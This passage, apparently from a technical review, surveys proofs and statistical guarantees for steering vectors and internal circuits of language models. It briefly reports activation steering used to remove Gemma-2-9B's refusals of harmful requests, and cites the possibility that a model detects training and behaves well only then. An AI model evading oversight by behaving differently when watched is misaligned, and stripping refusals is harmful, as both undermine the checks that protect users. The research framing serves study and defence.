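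| Medical questions | Box around rephrased sentences | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The tiny cubes for medical questions had the best proof rate in the table but contained only 10 of 11,209 variations. Casadio and colleagues describe such results as "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Boxes shaped by real variations did better, although the variations used to test them came from edits similar to those used to shape them. A more precise verifier raised the shaped boxes' proof rates to 11.69 percent for robot questions and 61.57 percent for medical ones.

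A verified box can also contain vectors for sentences that don't belong in its class. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rephrasing doesn't ask whether the listener is human. If its vector lies in a box verified for robot questions, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it as one.

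In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues show where the gap appears in a larger proof. Their example is a neural network that steers a car along a straight road in a changing cross-wind. The first part of the proof shows that the car stays on the road if its controller meets a certain condition, stated in metres. The second restates this condition in terms of the numbers the network receives, and the third shows that the network meets it. Existing tools can handle the first and third parts but are poorly suited to the second.

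For the car, the second part is only a change of units. The Vehicle software automatically converts "within 3.25 metres of the centre" to "between 0.09375 and 0.90625". For a task vector, the second part would have to show that a set of activations contains those of every prompt the user cares about, and that the winning token is a correct translation, which a change of units cannot do.

### Later tokens

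A model writes a multi-token answer in a loop, adding each new token to the text and running again. Proving a contract for the whole answer therefore requires an invariant, as it would for a loop in a program. Here the invariant is a set of states that the model never leaves as it adds tokens.

Even a single transplant affects this loop. The model stores keys and values for every past token, and its attention heads read them when processing later tokens. Adding v at one token changes that token's stored keys and values in the layers above, which can affect every later token. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) warns that the effects compound when steering is repeated at every token, and proposes changing the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt. This would make a contract easier to write because the intervention ends before the answer begins,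 but the proof would still have to follow its influence on every later token.

The contract must also state how the model chooses tokens. If it always takes the token with the highest logit, each prompt has one answer. But models often sample from the softmax probabilities, which are all above zero. Unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, a contract for a model that samples can guarantee only a minimum probability of the right answer.

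### Contracts for sums of vectors

Hoare's rule combines commands that run in sequence, provided that the first one's postcondition implies the second one's precondition, but it does not combine two contracts that each describe a vector added alone. In the small network, adding either (−0.5, 0) or (0, −0.5) alone gives a margin of 0.5 − |x₁ − x₂|, so each vector satisfies the contract that the network outputs "match" exactly when the inputs are at most 0.5 apart. Adding both gives a margin of 1 − |x₁ − x₂|, which is never negative, so the network always outputs "match".

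Frame conditions can also fail when two vectors are added, even if each vector provably causes no side effect alone. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(t − 1), and t is normally 0. A vector that raises t by 1 leaves the neuron's output at 0, but two such vectors together raise t to 2 and the output to 1.

The vectors in the first example, (−0.5, 0) and (0, −0.5), interfere even though they are at right angles. In practice, right angles do seem to help. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) combined vectors for different behaviours in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, adding each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. A vector for the output language combined more reliably with another vector than with one for short answers, which was further from perpendicular to it. On average, using the language and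 short-answer vectors together worked less well than asking for that language and a short answer in the prompt.

One of their examples of success is a short German answer about vaccination that contains the phrases "Kein Infektion" and "Kein Krankheit", both of which should begin with "Keine". The scoring covered language, length and relevance, so an answer could succeed despite a grammatical error. A frame condition that required correct grammar would have excluded this answer.

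*ORBIT* (2026) reports cosines further from zero between vectors for writing styles: −0.45 between "concise" and "expert", and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". If all the vectors have length 1, adding "expert" to "concise" reduces the push in the "concise" direction from 1 to 0.55, and adding "empathetic" to "casual" raises the push in the "casual" direction from 1 to 1.46, so a contract proved for a push of 1 doesn't cover either case.

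The evidence on where to add the vectors is mixed. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), every method of applying two vectors at once weakened the intended traits by at least 15 percent, and many answers were partly incoherent. Adding the vectors at different layers, as Kang and colleagues did, seemed to make the incoherence worse.

Programmers faced a similar problem with processes that run at the same time and share variables. In the 1970s, Susan Owicki and David Gries proposed checking that no step of one process invalidates a condition used in the other's proof. For a second vector w, this would mean checking that every set of activations in the proof for v still contains those activations after w shifts them. No bounded set contains all its points after a nonzero shift, so the proof for v would have to start with a larger set that allows for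 the shift by w. Larger sets give looser bounds. The alternative is to treat each sum of vectors as a new vector and prove its contract from scratch. If users could switch on any combination of ten vectors, this would take 1,023 proofs.

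## Which claims about a model's internal parts have been proved?

Researchers have proved several kinds of claim about networks' internal parts, but none of these proofs certifies a transplanted task vector. The proofs cover tiny transformers with a single attention head, circuits in image classifiers, sparse replacements for single layers of language models, and one rebuilt circuit in a model the size of GPT-2. Their methods and the precision they lose suggest what a proof about a task vector would involve.

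### Shorter proofs from better explanations

If a model has a finite number of inputs, running it on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues asked whether understanding a model could shorten such a proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one attention head, no multilayer perceptron and a 32-dimensional residual stream. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the models answered 99.92 percent of them correctly on average.

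The researchers set out to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all inputs. In each proof, a program C computes a number from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument Q shows that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The full proof for a particular model is Q plus a record of running C. Q is much shorter than that record, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

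In their explanation of the models, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is one smaller, and it copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number usually gets the highest logit.

The way attention averages its inputs already shortens the proof. Take the input 50, 12, 7, 30 and any wrong answer. The correct answer's lead over the wrong one is a weighted average with one term per token. Multiplying it by the total weight, which is positive, turns it into a sum. If we ignore the small effect of token order, this sum is

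F + g(12) + g(7),

where F is the contribution of the largest number and the last one. Suppose the model is right on 50, 12, 12, 30 and on 50, 7, 7, 30. Then F + 2g(12) and F + 2g(7) are both positive. Adding them and halving the result shows that F + g(12) + g(7) is positive too, so the model is also right on the original input. It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

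With this shortcut, and an allowance for the worst effect of token order, the proof took about 2²⁵ operations instead of 2⁴⁷, roughly four million times fewer. The average bound was 95.3 percent. The models got a further 4.6 percent of inputs right, and for these the proof in effect raised a false alarm.

Shorter proofs gave looser bounds. One that used only two numbers at a time took about 2²¹ operations and gave a bound of 70.2 percent. It saves work by bounding parts of the calculation separately, so the same quantity can take different values in different parts. For example, if y and z lie between 0 and 1, the smallest value of y + (0.1z − y) is 0. Minimising the two terms separately gives 0 and −1, which add up to −1, because y is 0 in the first term and 1 in the second.

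Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving an average from one part to the other. Averaged over z, the second part is 0.05 − y. Moving this into the first part makes the first part 0.05 and the second 0.1z − 0.05, and their minima add up to 0. The trick relies on knowing that the second part depends mostly on y, which is the kind of fact we can learn from an explanation of the model. Without the trick, a proof of about the same length gave a bound of only 34.9 percent.

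According to the explanation, attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same length that used this simplification, the bounds also tended to be tighter for models that fitted it more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to assess how accurate and simple any explanation is.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a task that earlier papers had explained in conflicting ways. Their networks had one hidden layer and combined two permutations (reorderings) of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs. They could not get a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations. Their own explanation let them prove that 45 percent of the networks were at least 95 percent accurate, in a third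 of the time that trying every pair would take.

Under this explanation, the score of an answer z for the pair x and y depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ undoes x. As z runs through all 120 permutations, so does this combination. The correct answer therefore has the same lead over the other answers on every pair, and 120 scores are enough to calculate it. A real network matches this explanation only approximately, so the verifier builds an idealised network from the explanation and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. A pair counts as proved if the lead is too large for these differences to overturn.

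The verifier's lower bound on accuracy holds even if the explanation is false, though the bound may be poor because a false explanation can produce an idealised network far from the real one. By contrast, the tests of Palumbo and colleagues miss any mismatch that doesn't occur in the sampled inputs.

Neither of the two tasks involves a transformer with a multilayer perceptron. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) partly fills this gap by formally proving how the ReLU layer works in networks trained on addition with remainders. Together, the neurons approximate an integral, as adding up thin strips approximates the area under a curve.

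### Errors without structure

An explanation never accounts for every number in a trained network, so a proof has to assume the worst case for whatever is left unexplained. If a hundred unexplained contributions each have size 0.01 and unknown sign, the proof must allow for a total of 1, although random signs would usually give around 0.1.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with a single attention head. Its attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and a simple pattern closely approximates that product. When they simplified each matrix separately to reduce computation, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They could rule out the worst case only by multiplying out the full matrices.

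Deeper networks make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to derive a compact proof automatically from a crosscoder, a trained dictionary that describes the activations of all layers with one shared list of features. This would remove the need to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. Let εₗ bound the distance between the real activation after layer l and the crosscoder's version of it. Then

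εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + τₗ,

where Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two activations, and τₗ is the new error that arises at this layer.

A function vector added at layer 9 of GPT-J passes through about 19 more layers. If each layer could double the error it receives, an initial error of 0.001 could grow to more than 500, even if no layer added an error of its own. Real errors rarely grow like this, but the proof would have to show that they can't.

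Part of τₗ comes from several features acting on the same neuron. If one feature contributes 2 and another −3, the neuron outputs ReLU(2 − 3) = 0, whereas treating the features separately would give ReLU(2) + ReLU(−3) = 2. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for about 30 percent of the total input to a neuron on average. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80 percent but increased reconstruction error by about 20 percent. The bounds are informative within a single multilayer perceptron, but for the full model they are still too loose to guarantee anything.

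### Circuits that match a network throughout a region

Compact proofs bound a model's accuracy over all its inputs. A more modest aim is to show that a circuit computes nearly the same thing as the whole network on a limited set of inputs. Researchers usually test this on samples, but in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove it for every point in a continuous region.

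Let f(z) be the network's output on input z, and let f_C(z | α) be the circuit's output when every component outside the circuit has the fixed activation α. The circuit is input-robust on a region Z if

‖f_C(z | α) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where δ is a chosen tolerance. Most verifiers handle one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues stack the network and a copy of the circuit into a single larger network, with the same input going to both. A standard verifier, in their case α,β-CROWN, can then bound the difference between the two outputs.

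The small network that computes p + q, with p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and q = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), shows why the input region matters. If x₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4, q is always 0, so a circuit that keeps p and fixes q at 0 matches the network exactly. But over all inputs between 0 and 1, the circuit's output can differ from the network's by as much as 1.

The method finds a circuit by starting with the whole network and removing components one by one. It leaves a component out only if the verifier proves that the smaller circuit still matches the whole network. For small regions around images, the table compares this method with the same search using sampled inputs. Circuit size is the average number of neurons for MNIST and the average number of image filters for the other datasets.

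| Images | Size, sampling | Sampled circuits that match throughout the region | Size, with proof | Time, with proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway views) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The proved circuits match in 100 percent of cases by construction, and they are only slightly larger. Sampling takes less than half a second per circuit, but most of the circuits it finds fail on some input close to the images they passed on.

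Hadad and colleagues also vary the activations outside the circuit. A circuit is patching-robust if its output on a given image stays within a tolerance δ of the network's output when those activations are set to any values that inputs in a region can produce. Of the circuits found by the usual method, which fixes those activations at zero or at their averages, 33 to 63 percent met this condition. When the search included verification, all the circuits met it, but the average time on CIFAR-10 rose to an hour and a half.

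Even a proved circuit may contain unnecessary components. Suppose three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, where each x is 0 or 1, and the network reports whether their sum is odd. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the answer is always x₂. Removing any single component gives wrong answers, so a search that removes one at a time stops immediately, even though the x₂ component is enough by itself. Hadad and colleagues prove that such a search can't stop with unnecessary components left if the circuit must be robust to both inputs and patches, the patches come from a region at least as large as the inputs, and the patches may mix activations from different inputs freely.

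Patching transplants activations, so patching-robustness is a proved claim about a whole set of transplanted activations. But it guarantees that the output stays almost unchanged, whereas a task vector is supposed to change it. The stacking method may be more useful for task vectors than the circuits themselves, because a frame condition compares M(x) with Mᵥ(x). Stacking the model with a copy of itself with v inserted could give a verifier both at once.

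### Stand-ins for the layers of a language model

Stacking works for language models too if each proof covers only a small part of the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply it to sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which researchers use to interpret activations. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation by combining a few features from a long list. A transcoder imitates the output of a multilayer perceptron, also by combining a few features from a long list. Many of the features have readable labels. For GPT-2, whose activations have 768 entries, the list has 24,576 features.

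For an autoencoder S and a set H of activations at one layer, the claim is that no entry of h − S(h) exceeds δ in absolute value for any h in H. The verifier, CORA, searches for the smallest δ it can prove, while a separate search for activations that violate the bound gives a lower limit on δ. The method scales well because an autoencoder has only one nonlinear layer. A typical proof for one sentence and one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. Ladner and Althoff obtained bounds for stand-ins for five language models with up to 2.6 billion parameters.

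The gap between the model and its stand-in was substantial and grew in later layers. The search for bad activations also found larger gaps in later layers, so the verifier's imprecision cannot be the only cause of the increase.

The researchers then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a loss that penalises the size of the whole set of possible errors. This cut the certified bound by about 90 percent and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14. The median bound for the worst entry was still about 50, although the input sets typically extended less than 1 from their centres. The bound was above 870 for a quarter of the sentences.

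The labels people read come from the most active features, so Ladner and Althoff also bounded how many of these must stay the same. The verifier computes the lowest and highest values each feature can take in H. A feature from the original top 20 is certain to stay there if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Only two or three of the 20 passed this test, even after retraining. In the researchers' experiments, rewording a sentence without changing its meaning often replaced many of its strongest features. GPT-2's predictions sometimes changed too, so the autoencoder may not be the only weak point.

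The scope of the proofs depends on how the researchers chose H. They ran several rewordings of each sentence through the model, recorded the activations of one word at the chosen layer, and set H to the smallest box that contained them. This box may miss some activations produced by other rewordings or by points between the recorded inputs. For example, suppose an earlier layer computes the distance of its input from 0.5, and the recorded inputs are 0 and 1. Both give 0.5, so the box at the next layer contains only 0.5. An input of 0.5, halfway between the recorded ones, gives 0, which is outside the box.

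The proofs are therefore sound for the boxes, but they don't show that the stand-in is faithful on every rewording of the sentence. A box around the 50 task vectors that Hendel and colleagues extracted for each task would have the same gap. The proofs also don't cover a steered activation unless it lies inside the box.

Closing the gap would require proving that everything a layer can produce from its own box lies in the next layer's box, and so on through the model. Ladner and Althoff propose such a chain but have not completed it. They report that the current boxes are about five times too small at layer 6 of GPT-2. Larger boxes would make the bounds looser. For the standard autoencoder, the median bound rose from 320 to 51,200 when the boxes extended 0.5 in every direction instead of 0.1.

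### A circuit rebuilt for verification

Researchers can also change the model to suit the verifier. Somani (2026) tried this in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* with a GPT-2-sized model, which had to close an open quotation with either a single or a double quotation mark. The claim covers only the choice between those two marks.

Somani first looked for circuits in the unmodified model. Several matched perfectly on the prompts used to find them but failed on one or a few new ones. A circuit for closing quotations got 511 of 512 new prompts right. For a similar task with brackets, only a circuit containing all 144 attention heads made no mistakes.

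The successful version required several changes to the model:

- It used LeakyReLU, which consists of two straight lines, in place of GPT-2's smooth activation function, and a variant of softmax that is also made of straight pieces.
- Somani removed all 25 layer normalisations with further training, which barely affected the model's ability to predict text.
- Short programs that choose positions by fixed rules about tokens replaced the learned attention patterns of two heads.

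The new model had to actually use the programs. In early attempts, Somani retrained all the weights, and the model learned to give the right answers without using the programs. In the final version, Somani froze every weight except those the program heads use to read and write. These weights have no effect when the heads are removed, so training them cannot create a new way to bypass the programs. However, the model could already answer most prompts without the programs, getting 1,256 of the 1,280 right with both heads removed.

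The final circuit has three connections: from the token vectors to the first multilayer perceptron, from that perceptron to one program head, and from the head to the logits. Somani proved four properties of the circuit on the 1,280 prompts: it always chooses the right mark, its choice does not depend on irrelevant content, each connection is necessary on at least some prompts, and small changes to the final activation never alter the choice. The check took 67 seconds and used exact arithmetic, which avoids the rounding problems of many verifiers.

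Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have been enough to prove that it chooses the right mark on each. The fourth property needs more, because it covers infinitely many activations. Let r be the final activation. The logit of token t is u(t)·r + b(t), where u(t) is the token's readout vector and b(t) a constant. If y is the right mark and t the wrong one, the margin is

m = w·r + b(y) − b(t), with w = u(y) − u(t).

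Now change each entry of r by at most ε, so that r becomes r + η. The margin becomes m + w·η. Entry i can lower it by at most ε|wᵢ|, which happens when ηᵢ has size ε and the opposite sign to wᵢ. The smallest possible margin is therefore

m − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = m − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values. The choice is safe as long as ε is smaller than the certified radius

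ρ = m / ‖w‖₁.

For example, if w = (2, −1, 1) and m = 0.8, the radius is 0.8/4 = 0.2. The change (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) lowers the margin by 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, to 0. Because an actual change reaches the bound, this test gives no false alarms. Across the 1,280 prompts, the smallest radius was 0.01515 and the median was 0.0226, so the claim holds for every prompt at ε = 0.01.

The calculation is this easy only because no nonlinear step follows the final activation. A vector v added there changes the margin by w·v on every prompt, so it always shifts the margin toward the same mark and performs no operation. The formula does not apply to function vectors, which act through many nonlinear layers.

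Somani claims the result only for the rebuilt model and the listed prompts. The result does not show that the original model closed quotations in this way, and the solver found an input outside the list on which the circuit fails.

### What the proofs cover

| Work | Object | Inputs covered | Property | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gross and colleagues | 151 one-layer transformers without multilayer perceptrons | All 16.8 million inputs | Minimum accuracy | Hand-written proofs based on an explanation | 95.3% with 2²⁵ operations, 70.2% with 2²¹ |
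| Hadad and colleagues | Circuits in image classifiers | Small regions around images, and ranges of patches | Circuit stays within δ of the network | Circuit and network stacked in one verifier query | 100% proved, against 9.5–46.5% for sampled circuits on input regions |
| Ladner and Althoff | Sparse stand-ins for single layers of language models | Boxes around recorded activations | Stand-in stays within δ of the layer | Difference between stand-in and layer bounded as a set | Bound cut by about 90%, 2–3 of the top 20 features kept |
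| Somani | Three-connection circuit in a rebuilt model of GPT-2's size | 1,280 prompts, and changes of up to 0.01 to the final activation | Right quotation mark, plus invariance, necessity and robustness | Exact arithmetic after changes to the model | All four properties proved |

No result in the table covers a language model's own later layers, a set of prompts too large to test, and a vector that triggers an operation all at once. The proof that covers the largest set of inputs is about the smallest models, which have no layers after the attention head to turn an added vector into an operation.

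The two proofs about language models limit the problem in different ways. Ladner and Althoff don't change the model but verify only one layer at a time, while Somani follows a circuit from input to output but had to rebuild the model first. For a task vector in an unmodified model, a verifier would have to follow the steered activation through all the later layers at once, or link layer-by-layer proofs with boxes that cover the steered activations.

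### Could AI write the proofs?

People wrote most compact proofs by hand, but AI has recently made formal proofs much faster to write. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, produced it in 24 days. It has about 43.1 million lines in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every logical step is valid. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work also exposed a problem in a published argument. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes another case, in which people had expected the work to take years.

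AI can reduce the work of proving claims about networks. It could write the argument Q and the program C for each new model, and a proof checker would catch its mistakes. Ladner and Althoff already used AI tools to formalise their proofs in Lean, including the steps that their verifier's soundness depends on.

Proofs stay just as long when they can be written faster. Axiom's proof has nearly 2,900 lines of Lean for each page of the original. Anthropic explains that Lean requires every step, including the obvious ones that human authors leave out. In a proof about a network, most of the length comes from the record of running C. For the models that pick the largest of four numbers, testing every input takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, and a fifth number would multiply this by about 80. Proving C correct once and then running it avoids writing out the record, but the run takes just as many operations.

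AI could make the proofs shorter by finding better explanations. The verifier of Wu and colleagues can use an explanation from any source without assuming it is correct, so an AI could propose thousands and keep the one that gives the best bound. In the models of Gross and colleagues, human understanding shortened the proof by a factor of four million. A similar reduction for the later layers of a language model would depend on whether those layers have enough structure to explain. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up across layers. If so, a short worst-case proof may not exist.

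## Can a statistical guarantee take the place of a proof?

Nobody can yet prove that a task vector works on every prompt in a large set, but anyone who can run the model can test the vector on a random sample of those prompts. The results give an upper limit on how often the vector fails across the whole set, with a stated risk that the limit is wrong.

Suppose the vector fails on a randomly drawn prompt with probability p. The chance that n independent prompts all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.1 percent, 3,000 prompts would all succeed slightly less than 5 percent of the time. After 3,000 successes in a row, a tester can therefore claim that p is below 0.1 percent, and this way of making claims goes wrong at most 5 percent of the time. In general,

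(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Palumbo and colleagues, for example, found no mismatches in the parsing step of their explanation in 80,000 formulas. The rule gives 3/80,000, or about 0.004 percent, which is the limit they reported. Nadaf's plural vector was right on all 90 words in one model, so its failure rate could still be as high as 3.3 percent, even if the 90 words were a random sample of the nouns that users will enter.

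The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the rule to samples that contain failures. If k of n trials fail, the upper limit is the highest true failure rate at which k or fewer failures would still occur at least 5 percent of the time. Somani's first circuit for closing quotations got 511 of 512 new prompts right, so its observed failure rate is 0.2 percent and the upper limit is 0.9 percent. A two-sided interval, with 2.5 percent on each side, runs from 0.005 to 1.1 percent.

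The sample must consist of new prompts, because results on the prompts used to choose a vector's layer and strength will be too favourable. Testing many vectors also requires more prompts for each. For claims about all 1,023 combinations of ten vectors to be true at once with 95 percent confidence, each may be wrong only 0.05/1,023 of the time. That requires about 9,900 successes in a row per combination instead of 3,000.

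### Probably approximately correct

Computer scientists call such a claim "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately" refers to the tolerated failure rate, here 0.1 percent, and "probably" to the 95 percent confidence.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) use PAC bounds in *GenCtrl* to study which outputs a user can get from a model at all. They treat a conversation as a control system. The state is the text so far, the input is whatever the user can choose, and the output is a fixed function of the reply, such as a formality score from 0 to 1. The input could be a steering vector, though their experiments mainly use prompts. An output is reachable from a starting text if some input produces it.

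Their first theorem assumes N possible outcomes, or N bins for a continuous score. If the number of independent samples m satisfies

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the samples include every outcome whose probability is at least p. To see why, note that m samples all miss one such outcome with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. They therefore miss at least one of the N with probability at most N(1 − p)ᵐ, and the formula keeps this below δ. With N = 1, p = 0.1 percent and δ = 5 percent, it gives 2,995 samples, in line with the 3/n rule. With two outcomes, "safe" and "unsafe", it gives 3,688.

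The second theorem is about outcomes that users can reach from nearly every starting text. Cheng and colleagues sample k starting texts, estimate the reachable outcomes for each, and keep the outcomes that all k have in common. Some of these may be mistakes, meaning that fewer than a share 1 − α of all starting texts can reach them. If

k ≥ log(εδ) / log(1 − α),

the total weight of the mistakes is below ε, with a confidence that depends on δ and on the errors in the k estimates. For α = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, k is 57. The theorem limits only this kind of mistake. An outcome that is reachable from 95 percent of starting texts would survive all 57 comparisons only about 5 percent of the time, so the method can make a model look less controllable than it is.

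Neither theorem assumes anything about how the model works, so no property of the model has to be proved or measured first. Both theorems require independent samples and bounded measurements, which an experimenter can ensure.

The theorems also cover a weaker property than a task vector needs. In one experiment, users asked for stories of a given formality. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could produce the whole range of formality within five turns, while SmolLM3-3B could not. But a model that can produce every level of formality may not produce the one requested. Without examples, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

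### Steering as a control problem

Other researchers apply control theory to the steering itself. They treat the layers of a model as successive moments and the steering vector as a correction at each layer.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, define the error e(k) as the average difference at layer k between activations on desired and undesired prompts. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of this difference, which engineers call proportional control. Nguyen and colleagues add a term for the sum of past errors and another for the latest change:

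u(k) = K_p e(k) + K_i [e(0) + … + e(k − 1)] + K_d [e(k) − e(k − 1)].

The sum removes an error that proportional control leaves behind. Suppose steering halves the error at each layer, the layer passes on 0.9 of what remains, and other effects add 0.11. The error settles at 0.2, the solution of e = 0.45e + 0.11. With the sum included, the correction keeps growing as long as there is an error, until it cancels the 0.11.

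Their stability theorem for the first two terms requires certain limits at every layer. Let A(k) be the average Jacobian of layer k. If the size of A(k) is at most M, the size of A(k)(I − K_p) is at most q, and

q + Mh < 1, where h is the size of K_i,

then the error stays within a range set by the disturbances, and the second term cancels the part of the disturbance that steering can influence. Further theorems state that some choice of the third term preserves this stability, and that the third term doesn't make the first overshoot larger.

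Nguyen and colleagues assume these limits rather than prove them for a particular model. To support the assumption, they plot the error across the layers of a randomly initialised 150-layer network and of Qwen2.5-3B. Even if someone proved the limits, the theorems would cover only the average error. If one prompt has an error of 1 and another has an error of −1, the average is 0 although both are off target. This matters because Tan and colleagues found that some steering vectors pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way.

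Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, bound the error in individual runs. They choose a reference path through the layers, approximate each layer near it by a linear map Aₖ, and calculate in advance a matrix Kₖ that turns the current error into a correction. Let δₖ be a run's deviation from the reference path. Their theorem follows from applying this inequality at each layer:

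‖δₖ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖Aₖ − Kₖ‖ ‖δₖ‖ + ½Lₖ‖δₖ‖² + ‖εₖ‖.

Lₖ limits how far the layer departs from its linear approximation. εₖ is there because the reference path is an average over prompts and not a real run.

The theorem holds if each Lₖ really is an upper limit. Skifstad and colleagues estimate it by taking the largest value in a sample of runs, much as Daikon infers the range of a variable. An underestimate can reverse the conclusion. Suppose ‖Aₖ − Kₖ‖ is 0.5, ‖εₖ‖ is 0.1 and the deviation is 4. If L is estimated at 0.2, the bound on the deviation is 3.7 at the next layer and keeps shrinking at later layers. If the true L is 0.3, the bound is 4.5 at the next layer and keeps growing.

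In a test on Gemma-2-2B, the estimated bound held in all ten runs. It became looser on jailbreak prompts and Japanese prompts, although the steering remained stable.

A bound on activations also guarantees little about the text a model writes. When Skifstad and colleagues used their method to suppress refusals in Gemma-2-9B, the refusal rate on 104 harmful requests fell from 100 percent to 0. But the model gave the harmful answer only 14 percent of the time, and its other responses neither refused nor complied.

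Counting outputs can give a more useful guarantee than the theorem. In Llama-3-8B, the method reduced the share of toxic continuations from 5.14 to 0.12 percent, or six in 5,000 trials. If the trials were independent, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the toxic share would be 0.24 percent, without any assumptions about layers. Because the researchers tuned their settings for low toxicity, a proper guarantee would need new prompts.

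### Changed prompts and rare failures

Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not transfer to a new distribution of inputs, and the same is true of the 3/n rule. But if no prompt is more than c times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of c, so a limit of 0.1 percent becomes 1 percent when c is 10.

No such factor limits an attacker, who can use one failing prompt every time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) raises the further possibility that a model might detect signs that it is in training and behave well only then. In that case, even a very large sample of test prompts would be misleading.

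Some failures are also too rare to sample. To keep the chance of any failure in a million uses below 1 percent, the failure rate has to be below about one in 100 million. Showing this by the 3/n rule would take 300 million successes in a row.

### Estimating what sampling cannot reach

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, study how to estimate such small probabilities with far fewer runs. They estimated how often a given token would have the highest logit in transformers with one, two and four layers, using prompts made of independently drawn tokens. They established the true probabilities with 4.3 billion runs and chose tokens for which these were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to have the highest logit even once under ordinary sampling.

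One approach, importance sampling, draws prompts from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million, and the new distribution makes the prompts that produce it 100,000 times as likely. The output then appears in 10 percent of runs, and each appearance counts as 1/100,000. But the method has to find prompts that produce the output, and if it finds none, it estimates the probability as zero.

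The other approach works with activations and needs no such prompts. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token. It treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Suppose the first part, a, is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second, b, is 1 when a is 0 and 0 otherwise. They are uncorrelated. If the token requires a = 1 and b = 1, it never occurs, but the method estimates its probability as 1/9. If it requires a = 0 and b = 1, its true probability is 1/3, but the estimate is still 1/9. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound.

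Importance sampling was more accurate in Wu and Hilton's tests, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. They still see a reason to pursue the other approach. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

Their comparison depended on a correction fitted using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without that correction. The importance sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimated probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into more common steps. For example, if a tenth of the remaining activations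 pass each of six steps, the event's probability is one in a million. The method's estimates were less biased but more scattered, and they depend on how well a simple distribution fitted to the activations describes the real ones.

The best method depends on how serious each kind of error is. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did best because it tended to overestimate. A sound analyser also errs on the side of false alarms, but a proof guarantees that its errors go in that direction.

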